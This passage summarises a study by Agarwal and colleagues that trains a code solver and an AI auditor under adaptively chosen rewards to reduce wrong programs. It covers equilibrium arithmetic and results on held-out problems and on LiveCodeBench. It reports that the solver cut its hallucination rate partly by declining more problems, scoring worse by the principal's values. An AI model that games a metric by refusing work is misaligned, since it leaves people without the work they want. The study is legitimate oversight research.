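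Their theory explains why a fixed penalty may not eliminate bad answers. Suppose the solver gains 1 by passing off a bad answer, and its reward is 4 lower if the auditor catches it. The solver is indifferent between good and bad answers when the auditor checks 25% of them. Suppose the auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm, and loses 0.1 for each check. It is indifferent about checking when 60% of the answers are good, because 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0. These two rates form the only equilibrium.

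If the designer doubles the solver's penalty to 8, the equilibrium rate of checking falls to 12.5% because the harsher penalty makes checking less necessary, but the share of good answers stays at 60%. To improve the answers, the designer has to change the auditor's reward. Setting it to 4 for each bad answer caught would raise the share of good answers to about 87%. Even then, models that learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium, which is why Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training.

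Their controller chooses among eight sets of rewards. It trains both models under one set and measures the results on separate problems. It then tends to choose the sets that have done best, while still trying the others. It scores the results by the principal's preferences: 1 for a correct program that the auditor passes, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that nobody catches.

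The solver and auditor were both versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Agarwal and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all problems, including those the solver declined, for which it wrote a wrong program. On problems held out from training, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with the adaptive rewards. The alternatives, which included fixed rewards and training the solver alone, ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. The adaptive rate was 52% lower than the best of these.

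The improvement was smaller on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The solver trained with adaptive rewards submitted wrong programs for 56.75% of 400 problems, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness. This is a relative fall of 32%, or about 27 percentage points.

The hallucination rate fell partly because the adaptive solver declined more often, and a solver that declined every problem would have a rate of zero. The adaptive solver was right more often when it submitted a program, but it solved fewer of the 400 problems than the fixed-reward solver. By the principal's own table of values, it did worse on LiveCodeBench than the fixed-reward solver, the solver trained alone and the original model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the balance it had learned between answering and declining did not suit the new problems.

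The results come from a single training run for each method. They also depend on running every program against tests with known results, so the experiment doesn't show how the controller would perform for a principal that had to rely on its own judgment.
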